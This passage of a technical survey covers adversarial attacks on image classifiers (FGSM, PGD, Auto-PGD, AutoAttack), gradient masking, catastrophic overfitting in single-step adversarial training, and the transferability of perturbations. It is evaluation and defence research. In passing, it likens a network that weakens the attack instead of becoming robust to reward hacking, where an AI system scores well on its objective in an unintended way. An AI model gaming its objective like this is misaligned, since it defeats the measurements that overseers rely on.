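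Iteration can add little when a single step already causes almost every input to be misclassified. FGSM at this budget cut the accuracy of the same kind of MNIST network with ordinary training from 99.2% to 6.4%, so even a perfect attack could have lowered it by only another 6.4 points. But a single step is not always this effective against an undefended network, since the ImageNet one kept more than a third of its accuracy under FGSM.

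Extra steps stop helping because the loss levels off. Mądry and colleagues plotted 20 PGD runs for the same image and found that the loss stopped rising after a few steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* likewise found that average loss levelled off before the end of a 20-step attack. Once a run reaches a peak, more steps of the same size rarely get it to a higher one.

### The restart study

Mądry and colleagues then tested whether PGD could reach a higher loss from other starting points. For five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. This held for both normally and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

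The runs reached different peaks. The peaks were about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. On a straight line from one peak to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. These results suggest many separate peaks of similar height.

Restarts can lower accuracy even when the peaks they find have similar losses. If an image's peaks are all near the line between a correct answer and a mistake, a slightly higher one is enough to cause a mistake. This can explain why 20 restarts of a 40-step attack lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% in the MNIST table.

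Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this evidence that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher losses than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, with "first-order" meaning that it uses gradients but not curvature. They compared this to cryptography, which assumes that adversaries have limited computing power rather than trying to rule out every conceivable attack.

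They acknowledged that their search might have missed isolated, much higher peaks. Ten images are also a small sample, even with many restarts for each. And the conjecture is about what PGD can find with enough computation, so it doesn't show whether any particular run of PGD was good enough.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, showed how much that last point matters. They attacked several defended MNIST networks at the same perturbation budget of 0.3. One of the defences, logit squeezing, penalises large output scores during training.

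| PGD settings | Accuracy with logit squeezing | Accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 0.01 | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| 200 steps of about 0.2 | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 restarts | 5.0% | 88.0% |

The larger and longer steps alone removed almost half of the apparent robustness of the network with logit squeezing. Restarts removed nearly all of the rest but required two million gradients per image. Plots of the final losses showed that, for some images, PGD found successful perturbations from only a few starting points. Accuracy on the adversarially trained network fell by 7 points in total, which is much closer to what one would expect from the restart study.

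These results show that the close clustering of losses depends on how the network was trained. Logit squeezing had distorted the loss around each image, an example of gradient masking, which made the network look more robust under a standard PGD run than it was. The results do not refute the conjecture, since every attack in the table was PGD.

### Why a fixed step size can fail

In the two-feature example, an attack with a step size of 1 moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both gradient signs are negative there, so the next step returns it to (0, 0). The attack keeps alternating between these two points, and its loss never rises above 0. With a step size of 0.01, the attack moves in the right direction but too slowly, and its loss is only 0.48 after 20 steps. With a step size of 0.5, it reaches the maximum in four steps.

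An attacker cannot know the right size in advance, because it depends on how quickly the gradient turns. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified three related weaknesses in standard PGD:

- Its fixed step size does not guarantee convergence, even on simple convex problems.
- It takes the same steps whether it has 20 iterations or 1,000, and the loss usually levels off early. A large number of iterations is therefore poor evidence that an attack was strong.
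- It does not check whether the loss is still rising, so it cannot respond when progress stops.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to carry a feature from one end of its allowed range to the other. It reviews progress at fixed checkpoints, after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step attack. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since that checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After each halving, the attack resumes from the best point so far. Each update also carries over part of the previous one, which smooths the path while the steps are large.

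Auto-PGD first searches widely, then improves the best result it has found. The user chooses only the number of iterations. With more iterations, the attack raises the loss more slowly at first but eventually reaches a higher value.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 defended networks and found a modest average gain. With cross-entropy, the usual negative-log loss, the best fixed-step version reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%. On 32 of the 43 networks, Auto-PGD did better than whichever fixed-step version worked best on that network. This comparison is demanding because someone using fixed-step PGD would have to try all six versions to find the best one.

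Cinà and colleagues found a similar pattern on five CIFAR-10 networks. Measured against the best results of all the attacks they tested, FGSM scored 62.9%, the basic iterative method 94.6% and Auto-PGD 97.5%. No attack that ranked first for any type of budget used a fixed step size. But most of the improvement came from iterating, and adapting the step size added about three points. Auto-PGD also took about 90 times as long to run as FGSM.

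### AutoAttack

Changing the loss function helped Croce and Hein more than changing the step size. When a network gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large number can cause this without changing its answers.

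Their alternative divides one difference between scores by another. For a correctly classified input, it is

−(highest score − second highest) / (highest score − third highest)

With scores of 10, 6 and 2, the ratio is −0.5, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 98%. Multiplying the scores by 100 raises that probability to almost 100% but leaves the ratio at −0.5, so the attack still has a useful gradient. Auto-PGD with this loss reduced the average accuracy of the 43 networks to 48.53%, 5.5 percentage points lower than with cross-entropy.

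AutoAttack combines four attacks, each with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD with a version of the ratio loss that aims for a chosen wrong class, repeated for nine classes;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes a mistake, also for nine classes;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, without using gradients.

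Each of the three gradient-based attacks takes 100 steps per run, and Square Attack can query the network up to 5,000 times. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. Combining them helps because an attack that fails badly on one network may work well on another, and attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defence papers, excluding randomised defences. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, who had tested it with 200 steps and 180 restarts. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of that result with far less computation.

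The released versions of the networks trained by Mądry and colleagues held up comparatively well:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | MNIST, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14% | 98.53% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 90.57% |
| Auto-PGD, ratio loss | 44.28% | 90.57% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| All four combined | 44.04% | 88.50% |

On CIFAR-10, the full combination of attacks lowered accuracy to less than two points below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured with 20 PGD steps. This supports their claim that PGD was already close to the best that a gradient-based attack could do against that network. On MNIST, however, the strongest attack was the one that used no gradients. The conjecture does not cover such attacks, but Mądry and colleagues had expected their networks to be even more robust against attackers who had no access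 to gradients.

### What evaluators use in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains the usual final test for defended image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses it through the RobustBench benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. The paper runs it at several budgets on 1,024 images.

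Plain PGD is still common during training, when evaluators need many quick measurements. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) runs PGD on a validation set after every pass through the training data, to detect when robustness starts to decline. It then tests the finished networks with Auto-PGD and AutoAttack.

Testing with PGD alone can still overstate a network's robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack at the same budget. This gap of almost nine percentage points is larger than the improvement many new defences offer.

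*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a 40-step version of AutoAttack that omits FAB, the least effective of the four attacks. It argues that vulnerable images usually fail early and that extra steps rarely break the robust ones. The diminishing returns on CIFAR-10 support this reasoning for adversarially trained networks, but the results for logit squeezing suggest that it may not hold for an unfamiliar defence.

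A stronger attack can make classifiers harder to compare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities besides robustness, uses a mixture of FGSM and PGD for its main results because AutoAttack pushed nearly all the networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness when a defence adds extra "dummy" classes to a network, according to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026). AutoAttack stops once the network scores any other class above the correct one, but such a defence can treat a dummy class as harmless. The attack can then reach its goal without causing a real mistake, and more steps towards the same goal would not help.

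## How resistance to one step can mislead

Adversarial training can use any attack, but it takes much less computation with a single-step one. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on single-step examples. Its accuracy was about 74% under the single-step attack, close to its 77.6% on unaltered images, but far lower under the iterative version. The table compares this network with an ordinary one at four budgets.

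| Attack | Training | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely class | Single-step adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Single-step adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
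| Basic iterative method | Single-step adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At a budget of 16, adversarial training added 44 points of accuracy under the single-step attack but less than one point under its iterative version. Under the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every budget.

The single-step results alone show that the attack missed some of the most harmful changes. Accuracy was 73.5% at a budget of 2 and 74.5% at a budget of 8, although an attacker with the larger budget can make every change that the smaller one allows.

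### Two ways to satisfy a single-step attack

Training on single-step examples lowers the loss at one attacked point per image. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a flexible network can achieve this in two very different ways:

- It can become robust, so that no change within the budget causes a high loss.
- It can bend the loss near each input so that the single step leads somewhere harmless, while harmful changes remain within the budget.

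They call the bent loss a degenerate solution. It can arise because the network's own parameters determine the gradient, so training can weaken the attack instead of strengthening the network. They compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

The degenerate solution is a case of gradient masking, in which the gradient misleads the attacker although mislabelled inputs still exist nearby.

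Suppose a classifier has a single feature, which the attacker may change by any amount δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is 0.5 − 0.1δ + 0.6δ³. With two classes, the classifier makes a mistake when the loss exceeds 0.69, which happens for changes above about 0.76. But the gradient at the original input is −0.1, so FGSM lowers the feature by 1, which reduces the loss to 0. This makes the input easier to classify, so training on it gives the network almost nothing to correct.

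### Signs of masking in a trained network

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate solution in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. On 1,000 images, the loss after a single step was on average 19% of the loss after an iterative attack for an ordinary network, and 7% for the adversarially trained one.

Training also removed most of the overlap between the directions of the two attacks. The average cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the trained one. Both values correspond to angles close to 90 degrees, but an ImageNet picture has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and two random directions in a space that large would have a cosine much closer to zero. The single step on the ordinary network therefore overlapped modestly with the stronger multi-step attack.

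The loss near the images was steeper in the adversarially trained network than in the ordinary one, with an average gradient length of 0.17 compared with 0.10. The single step therefore did not fail because the loss was nearly flat around each image, which would have been a sign of real robustness.

The best evidence comes from perturbations computed on other networks. An attacker who can use the target's own gradient should normally do better than one who must use another network's. The table gives error rates under the single-step attack at a budget of 16.

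| Target network | Training | Its own perturbations | Most damaging borrowed perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3 | Single-step adversarial | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step adversarial | 21.4% | 31.0% |

Both adversarially trained networks made more errors on perturbations computed from another network than on perturbations computed from their own parameters. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images. Its own perturbations raised that error rate by less than 5 percentage points, while those from another network raised it by 14.

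Perturbations computed on this network were also weaker against other networks, causing a 31.1% error rate on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. If training had only taught the network to withstand strong perturbations, those computed from its gradient should still have worked as well on other networks.

### A random move before the step

Plots showed that the loss bent most sharply very close to the original images. Tramèr and colleagues therefore designed an attack that still computes only one gradient but leaves this area first. It raises or lowers each pixel at random by half the budget, computes the gradient at the new point, and uses the other half of the budget to follow it.

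In the one-feature example, the gradient points the wrong way only when the feature is within about 0.24 of its original value. Beyond that distance in either direction, it points towards higher feature values, where the classifier makes mistakes.

| Attack | Path of δ | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 → −1 | 0 |
| Two gradient steps of 0.5 | 0 → −0.5 → 0 | 0.5 |
| Random move up, then one step | 0 → 0.5 → 1 | 1.0 |
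| Random move down, then one step | 0 → −0.5 → 0 | 0.5 |

The randomised attack succeeds half the time. Two gradient steps never succeed, because the first goes in the wrong direction and the second only undoes it. Many tiny steps from the original input would also fail, stopping at a low peak near −0.24.

Something similar happened on ImageNet, where these were the error rates at a budget of 16:

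| Target network | One step | Random move, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step adversarial | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Against the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random first move helped the attack more than a first move along the gradient. This was not true for the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, which probably had less severe gradient masking. The random move also helped against the ordinary network, which suggests that the loss surface is somewhat curved close to the images even after ordinary training.

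The randomised step is more useful for detecting the problem than for fixing it. When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on randomised single-step examples, its accuracy was more than 90% under that attack but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

The proposed remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training examples from other networks whose parameters stay fixed, so the network being trained cannot weaken those examples by changing the shape of its own loss. On two versions of Inception v3 trained this way, a single step reached 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss, compared with 7% before, and two gradient steps again did better than the randomised step. Masking had mostly gone, but iterative attacks computed on these networks still caused about as many errors as before.

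### Label leaking

A network can also learn to recognise the attack itself. Kurakin and colleagues trained another ImageNet network on FGSM examples and tested it with FGSM. The attack raised the network's accuracy from 76.6% on unaltered images to between 86.2% and 88.7%, depending on the perturbation budget.

They attributed this to FGSM using the correct label to compute its perturbation. A single step changes the image in a simple and predictable way, so the network can learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. They called this label leaking, and defined a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an attacked image made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it.

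The effect disappeared with single-step attacks that do not use the true label, which supports this account. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise. Kurakin's team therefore advised evaluators using FGSM to replace the true label with the network's most likely prediction.

Label leaking can be hard to notice when the attack also causes many errors. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an adversarially trained MNIST classifier from the original FGSM paper and found that it leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test images. For most budgets, FGSM caused more errors than there were leaked labels, so accuracy still fell and nobody had noticed the leak.

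Preventing label leaking does not prevent gradient masking. The network that scored about 74% had trained on examples aimed at the least likely class, which do not use the true label, and it was less accurate under the one-step attack than on unaltered images. Its accuracy still fell to 1.5% under the iterative attack. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on unaltered ones is a clear warning sign, but its absence is only weak evidence that a network is robust.

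### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking develops during training. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and compared FGSM with PGD as training progressed. After 4,000 batches, the two attacks raised the loss by similar amounts, but after 60,000, PGD raised it far more. On a network trained with PGD examples, the two attacks had similar effects on the loss throughout training.

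They also found that the FGSM-trained network's loss did not rise steadily as the FGSM budget grew, while the PGD-trained network's loss did. Evaluators can check for a steady rise without running an iterative attack.

Sometimes the change is abrupt. In catastrophic overfitting, a network in single-step training suddenly loses nearly all its accuracy under multi-step attacks but keeps resisting the attack it trains on. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded such a collapse by saving a network every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. These are the measurements from two consecutive saves:

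| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

One hundred batches is about a quarter of a pass through the training images, so someone who tests once per pass sees accuracy under PGD drop from 45% to 0.5% without warning. The usual training statistics still look good, because the network continues to resist FGSM and becomes more accurate on unaltered images.

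More frequent measurements give some warning. Pan found that the cosine between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. *SORA* proposes a similar check, which compares the gradient used to create an attacked image with the gradient at the attacked image. This adds almost no computation because single-step training already computes both gradients. In one run, their alignment began to drop about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

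A weak iterative test can miss the collapse too. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% while 10-step PGD was defeating the network. Each step was 2/255, so three steps could change a pixel by only 6/255, less than the full budget. Three steps also give the attack little chance to recover from a misleading start.

After single-step training, a network's accuracy can also be much lower under AutoAttack than under a long PGD run. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) tested more than 20 methods for speeding up adversarial training. A network trained with one of them, SSAT, kept 51.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. The gap was less than 4 points for a network trained with PGD and weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's recent weights.

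After a collapse, a network can do worse against a small perturbation than a larger one. *SORA* tested a collapsed network that had trained at a budget of 8/255 and found that it resisted FGSM at 6/255 but did badly at 2/255. The network had learned to handle only perturbations of roughly the size it saw in training.

### Why training does not correct the collapse

Pan argues that the training loss is nearly the same for a robust network and a collapsed one. The running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under 10-step PGD throughout the collapse. Pan moved in a straight line from these averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the FGSM examples at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to move the weights back.

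*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation closer to label leaking. It compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden weakness that makes a network give a particular answer whenever the input contains a certain trigger. On this account, the FGSM perturbations for each class share a faint pattern, and the network learns to identify the class from that pattern.

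To test whether shared patterns contribute to the collapse, they added a term to the training loss that pushed each perturbation away from its class average. At a budget of 16/255, the usual training ended with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under 10-step PGD. With the added term, the network did not collapse, and it ended with 44.2% under FGSM and 34.0% under PGD. This is good evidence that shared patterns contribute, although the term may also have helped by making the perturbations more varied.

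Zhao and colleagues also found that the perturbations for different classes overlapped more after a collapse than before, which is unexpected if the perturbations reveal the class. They answer that the trigger is only a weak component of each perturbation. Results in *SORA* fit their account better than this overlap does. A large network trained on FGSM examples with random starting points classified 92.1% of FGSM images correctly but only 84.1% of unaltered ones, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%.

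The two explanations are compatible. A pattern that reveals the class could let the network easily keep its training loss low, and the flat training loss would then explain why the network does not recover.

### What single-step training costs and achieves

Researchers keep working on single-step training because multi-step training takes so much computation. According to *SORA*, plain FGSM training needs two forward and two backward passes per batch, one pair to create the attacked images and one to update the weights, while training with 10-step PGD needs 11 of each.

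The difference in training time is smaller, partly because the more successful single-step methods add extra calculations. Pan and Yao trained every method for 100 passes through the data, with the same network design and no extra images. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and includes results for Pan's later method under the same rules.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
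|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6% | 26.2% | 18.7% | 30 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 minutes |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 minutes |

CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are also sets of small pictures, but they are harder than CIFAR-10 and have more classes. LIET, which removes label information during training, came within half a point of multi-step training on all three datasets in less than half the time. Plain FGSM training did not fall to zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against 10-step PGD on held-out images, which can be a version from before a collapse.

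The benchmark also reports that good single-step methods can beat standard PGD training, which scored 44.3% on CIFAR-10. The comparison favors the single-step methods because they used weight averaging and standard PGD training did not. Averaging alone raised the PGD result by about 6 points.

Reliability is a bigger problem than average accuracy. NuAT did well on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain FGSM on the other two datasets. ELLE averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Repeating training several times to get a good network can easily use up the time saved.

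*SORA* tries to avoid this by adjusting the size of the training attack's step. It estimates how much the loss bends along the attack direction by comparing the slope before and after the step. If v is a running average of the later slope divided by the earlier one, the largest allowed step is

α = min(16/255, 0.02 / (1 − v))

When the loss is nearly linear, v is close to 1 and the limit stays at 16/255. The limit starts to shrink when v falls below about 0.68. Each pixel value moves by a random amount between zero and this limit, so the network cannot adapt to a single perturbation size.

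On CIFAR-10, this method reached 43.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.2% for 10-step PGD training and 0% for plain FGSM. It needs only two passes in each direction per batch, the same as plain FGSM. (These networks trained under different conditions from those in the benchmark, so the scores are not directly comparable.)

The advantage was much larger on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which many earlier repairs fail. With the same settings as on CIFAR-10, the method kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two established single-step methods, N-FGSM and AAER, kept 1.9%. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its accuracy on PathMNIST under 10-step PGD from 18.8% to 37.1%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%.

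Pan's method trains with a loss that keeps the network's outputs on attacked and unaltered images close together, and runs 10-step PGD on held-out images after every pass through the data. If accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best, the method replaces the current weights with their running average. It matched multi-step training on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeded it on the other two datasets, in about half the time.

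The evidence for the reset is weaker than these scores suggest. In the reported runs, it never triggered on CIFAR-100 and triggered in only one of four runs on CIFAR-10. In that run, the network finished at 50.6% under AutoAttack with a threshold of 8 points, but at 7.9% with a threshold of 10, which delayed the reset by one pass. Pan also notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

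The reset also relies on an iterative test to detect problems, and that test can miss them. One network trained without the reset had 59% accuracy under 10-step PGD on the held-out images, so the rule would not have triggered a reset. On the test images, the network's accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack.

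## Whether a perturbation carries over to another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on their own model, called the source model, and needs only one query to the target. The goal is to fool the target, so an attack that often fails on the source model could still be the better choice if its perturbations transfer more often.

Kurakin and colleagues concluded in 2016 that this was the case, and that single-step attacks "are the best for mounting black-box attacks".

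### The 2016 claim and its two denominators

They compared four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a variant of Inception v3 with a different building block, and Inception v4. For each attack, they computed 1,000 adversarial images on one network at a budget of 16 and tested them on the other three. The table gives the results for images computed on one copy of Inception v3 and tested on the other.

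| Attack | Errors on the source, all images | Transfer rate | Errors on the target, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative method | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The transfer rate counts only images that the source model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, so it applies to an attacker who tests every image on their own model and submits only those that fool it. If the attacker submits every image instead, the last column is the relevant measure, and FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method almost disappears.

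These networks misclassify about 22% of images without any attack. If those images stay misclassified, FGSM newly fools the source network on about 430 images in 1,000 and the basic iterative method on about 560. Multiplying by the transfer rates gives a rough estimate of how many images fool both networks, about 240 for FGSM, 260 for the basic iterative method and 100 for the least-likely-class method. The basic iterative method gets slightly more successes than FGSM but needs about 130 more submissions. The transfer rate is therefore the right measure if each submission is risky or expensive, but a poor one if the attacker wants as many misclassified images as possible.

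The last column is flawed too, because it appears to include images that the target misclassifies even without the perturbation. The least-likely-class method's 32% is only about 10 points above the target's error rate on unperturbed images.

The near-tie also depends on the pair of networks. Averaged over all 12 pairs of different networks, the transfer rate was 54% for FGSM and 39% for the basic iterative method. The error rates over all images were 51% and 46%, so changing the denominator removes about two-thirds of the average gap. FGSM was ahead in every pair by both measures. Between the two copies of Inception v3, it also led by 28% to 17% when an error meant that the correct class was missing from the target's top five predictions.

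Transfer also depends heavily on the budget, and it can keep rising long after success on the source model levels off. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the budget from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source model rose by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target model rose by more than 20%.

### A test without the existing mistakes

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, avoided the problem of existing mistakes by using 1,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly. They used a budget of 16 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. Four of their networks had ordinary training, which gives 12 pairs of source and target. These are the average success rates over those pairs:

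| Attack | Average success on another network |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.6% |
| Basic iterative method | 24.2% |
| Iterative method with momentum | 52.4% |

FGSM fooled the target model more often than the basic iterative method did in 10 of the 12 pairs, although the iterative method fooled its source model at least 98.6% of the time. The choice of denominator therefore doesn't fully explain the 2016 finding. But the momentum version of the iterative method fooled the target more often than either of the others in every pair.

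With momentum, each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one. The method first rescales each gradient so that a single large one cannot dominate the total. It worked best when old gradients counted as much as new ones.

### The overfitting explanation

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit the source model. A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data and then does badly on new data. Similarly, a perturbation can exploit quirks of the source network and then fail on other networks. Two networks trained on the same task have similar class boundaries, but each also has small irregular regions of error that the other lacks. An attack that follows the source's gradient closely can move the input into one of those regions.

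Dong and colleagues extended the comparison, arguing that FGSM underfits because its linear approximation fails at large budgets, while the basic iterative method overfits. Their best evidence is that the basic iterative method's success on other networks gradually fell as they increased the number of steps from one to ten, but stayed high when they added momentum. Momentum also made successive perturbations point in more similar directions, which fits the idea that it carries the attack past irregular regions.

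A simpler factor, the overall length of the perturbation, may also contribute. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget. In an iterative attack with ten steps of 1.6, a pixel reaches the limit of 16 only if its gradient never changes sign. If the sign is reversed in three of the ten steps, the pixel ends up only 6.4 from its original value. Two attacks with the same limit per pixel can therefore make changes of very different overall length. Dong and colleagues mention that momentum produces longer perturbations and that this may help them transfer. The same issue arises with malware detectors. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) found that FGSM transferred better than PGD between them, but PGD's changes were on average 21.4% smaller.

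### Interactions between parts of a perturbation

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to formalize the overfitting explanation mathematically in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. They divided a perturbation into regions and measured the interaction between each pair. The interaction is the increase in loss from changing both regions together, minus the sum of the increases from changing each one alone.

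Their analysis approximates the loss using its gradient and curvature. Suppose the gradient has a component of size γ along a direction in which the curvature is λ, and let β be the total distance setting of the attack. A single step moves βγ in that direction. An attack with infinitely many tiny steps moves

γ × (e^(βλ) − 1) / λ

With β = 1 and no curvature, both attacks move γ. With a curvature of 2, the single step still moves γ but the multi-step attack moves about 3.2γ. The multi-step attack therefore moves further than the single step in directions where the loss curves upwards. Under the approximation, the sum of all interactions depends on this curvature, so the multi-step attack produces a total at least as large. Zhang and colleagues prove this both for equal β and for perturbations of equal length, so the result is not due to length alone.

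They argue that large interactions hurt transfer because two networks usually give an image the same top label but often rank different labels second. If the source ranks "dog" second for a picture of a cat, the attack will push the image towards "dog", which may not work on a target that ranks "horse" second. When the source spreads its remaining confidence evenly over several similar classes, interactions are smaller and the attack mainly weakens the correct label, which works on more networks. This explanation also fits the poor transfer of the least-likely-class method, which pushes each image towards the class the source ranks last.

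The proof covers less than the paper's title suggests. It mostly ignores the sign function and the clipping that real attacks of this kind use. It also assumes that the perturbation barely changes which ReLUs are active, although in the ExactLine experiments, FGSM perturbations crossed many boundaries where a ReLU switches on or off. The lower transfer of multi-step attacks is taken from earlier work, not derived.

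Experiments supporting the theory found a strong negative correlation between interactions and transfer, using 50 ImageNet images and four source networks. They kept perturbation length constant as a control, but all the perturbations came from iterative optimisation with different settings, so the experiments do not compare one-step attacks with iterative ones. The theory is a plausible explanation of overfitting, but the evidence for it is still thin.

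### CIFAR-10 points the other way

Mądry and colleagues tested transfer between independently trained CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8, using FGSM and seven-step PGD. The table gives the target's remaining accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. The wide network is the simple one with ten times as many filters per layer.

| Source | Target | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary training | Simple, ordinary training | 32.9% | 6.6% |
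| Wide, ordinary training | Wide, ordinary training | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD training | Wide, PGD training | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| Wide, ordinary training | Wide, PGD training | 85.6% | 86.0% |

Between two PGD-trained networks, PGD had a small lead of 2.8 points. FGSM did better in the last row, but both attacks had almost no effect there compared with the target's 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images. The first two rows are much stronger evidence against the 2016 claim, because PGD left accuracy at least 21 points lower than FGSM did between networks with ordinary training.

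The exact figures are hard to interpret because PGD images computed directly on the wide network left it with 4.1% accuracy, while those computed on its copy left it with 0.0%. Images computed directly on a network usually lower its accuracy more than images computed on a copy.

Close similarity between source and target probably helped PGD. Mądry and colleagues used networks with the same basic design because they expected transfer to be easiest between them, and a perturbation that exploits the source's quirks can still work on a target that shares them. Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because FGSM transferred slightly better between the two copies of Inception v3, which also had the same design.

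The total length of the attacks' steps also differed. On CIFAR-10, PGD's steps added up to 1.75 times the budget, so a pixel could reverse direction and still reach the limit. PGD did clearly better than FGSM there. In the 2016 tests, the total was 1.25 times the budget and the results were close. In the 2017 tests, the total equalled the budget and FGSM did better on most pairs. This pattern fits the point about overall length, but the data and networks also differed. For example, two networks should agree on the second-best label more often with ten classes than with a thousand.

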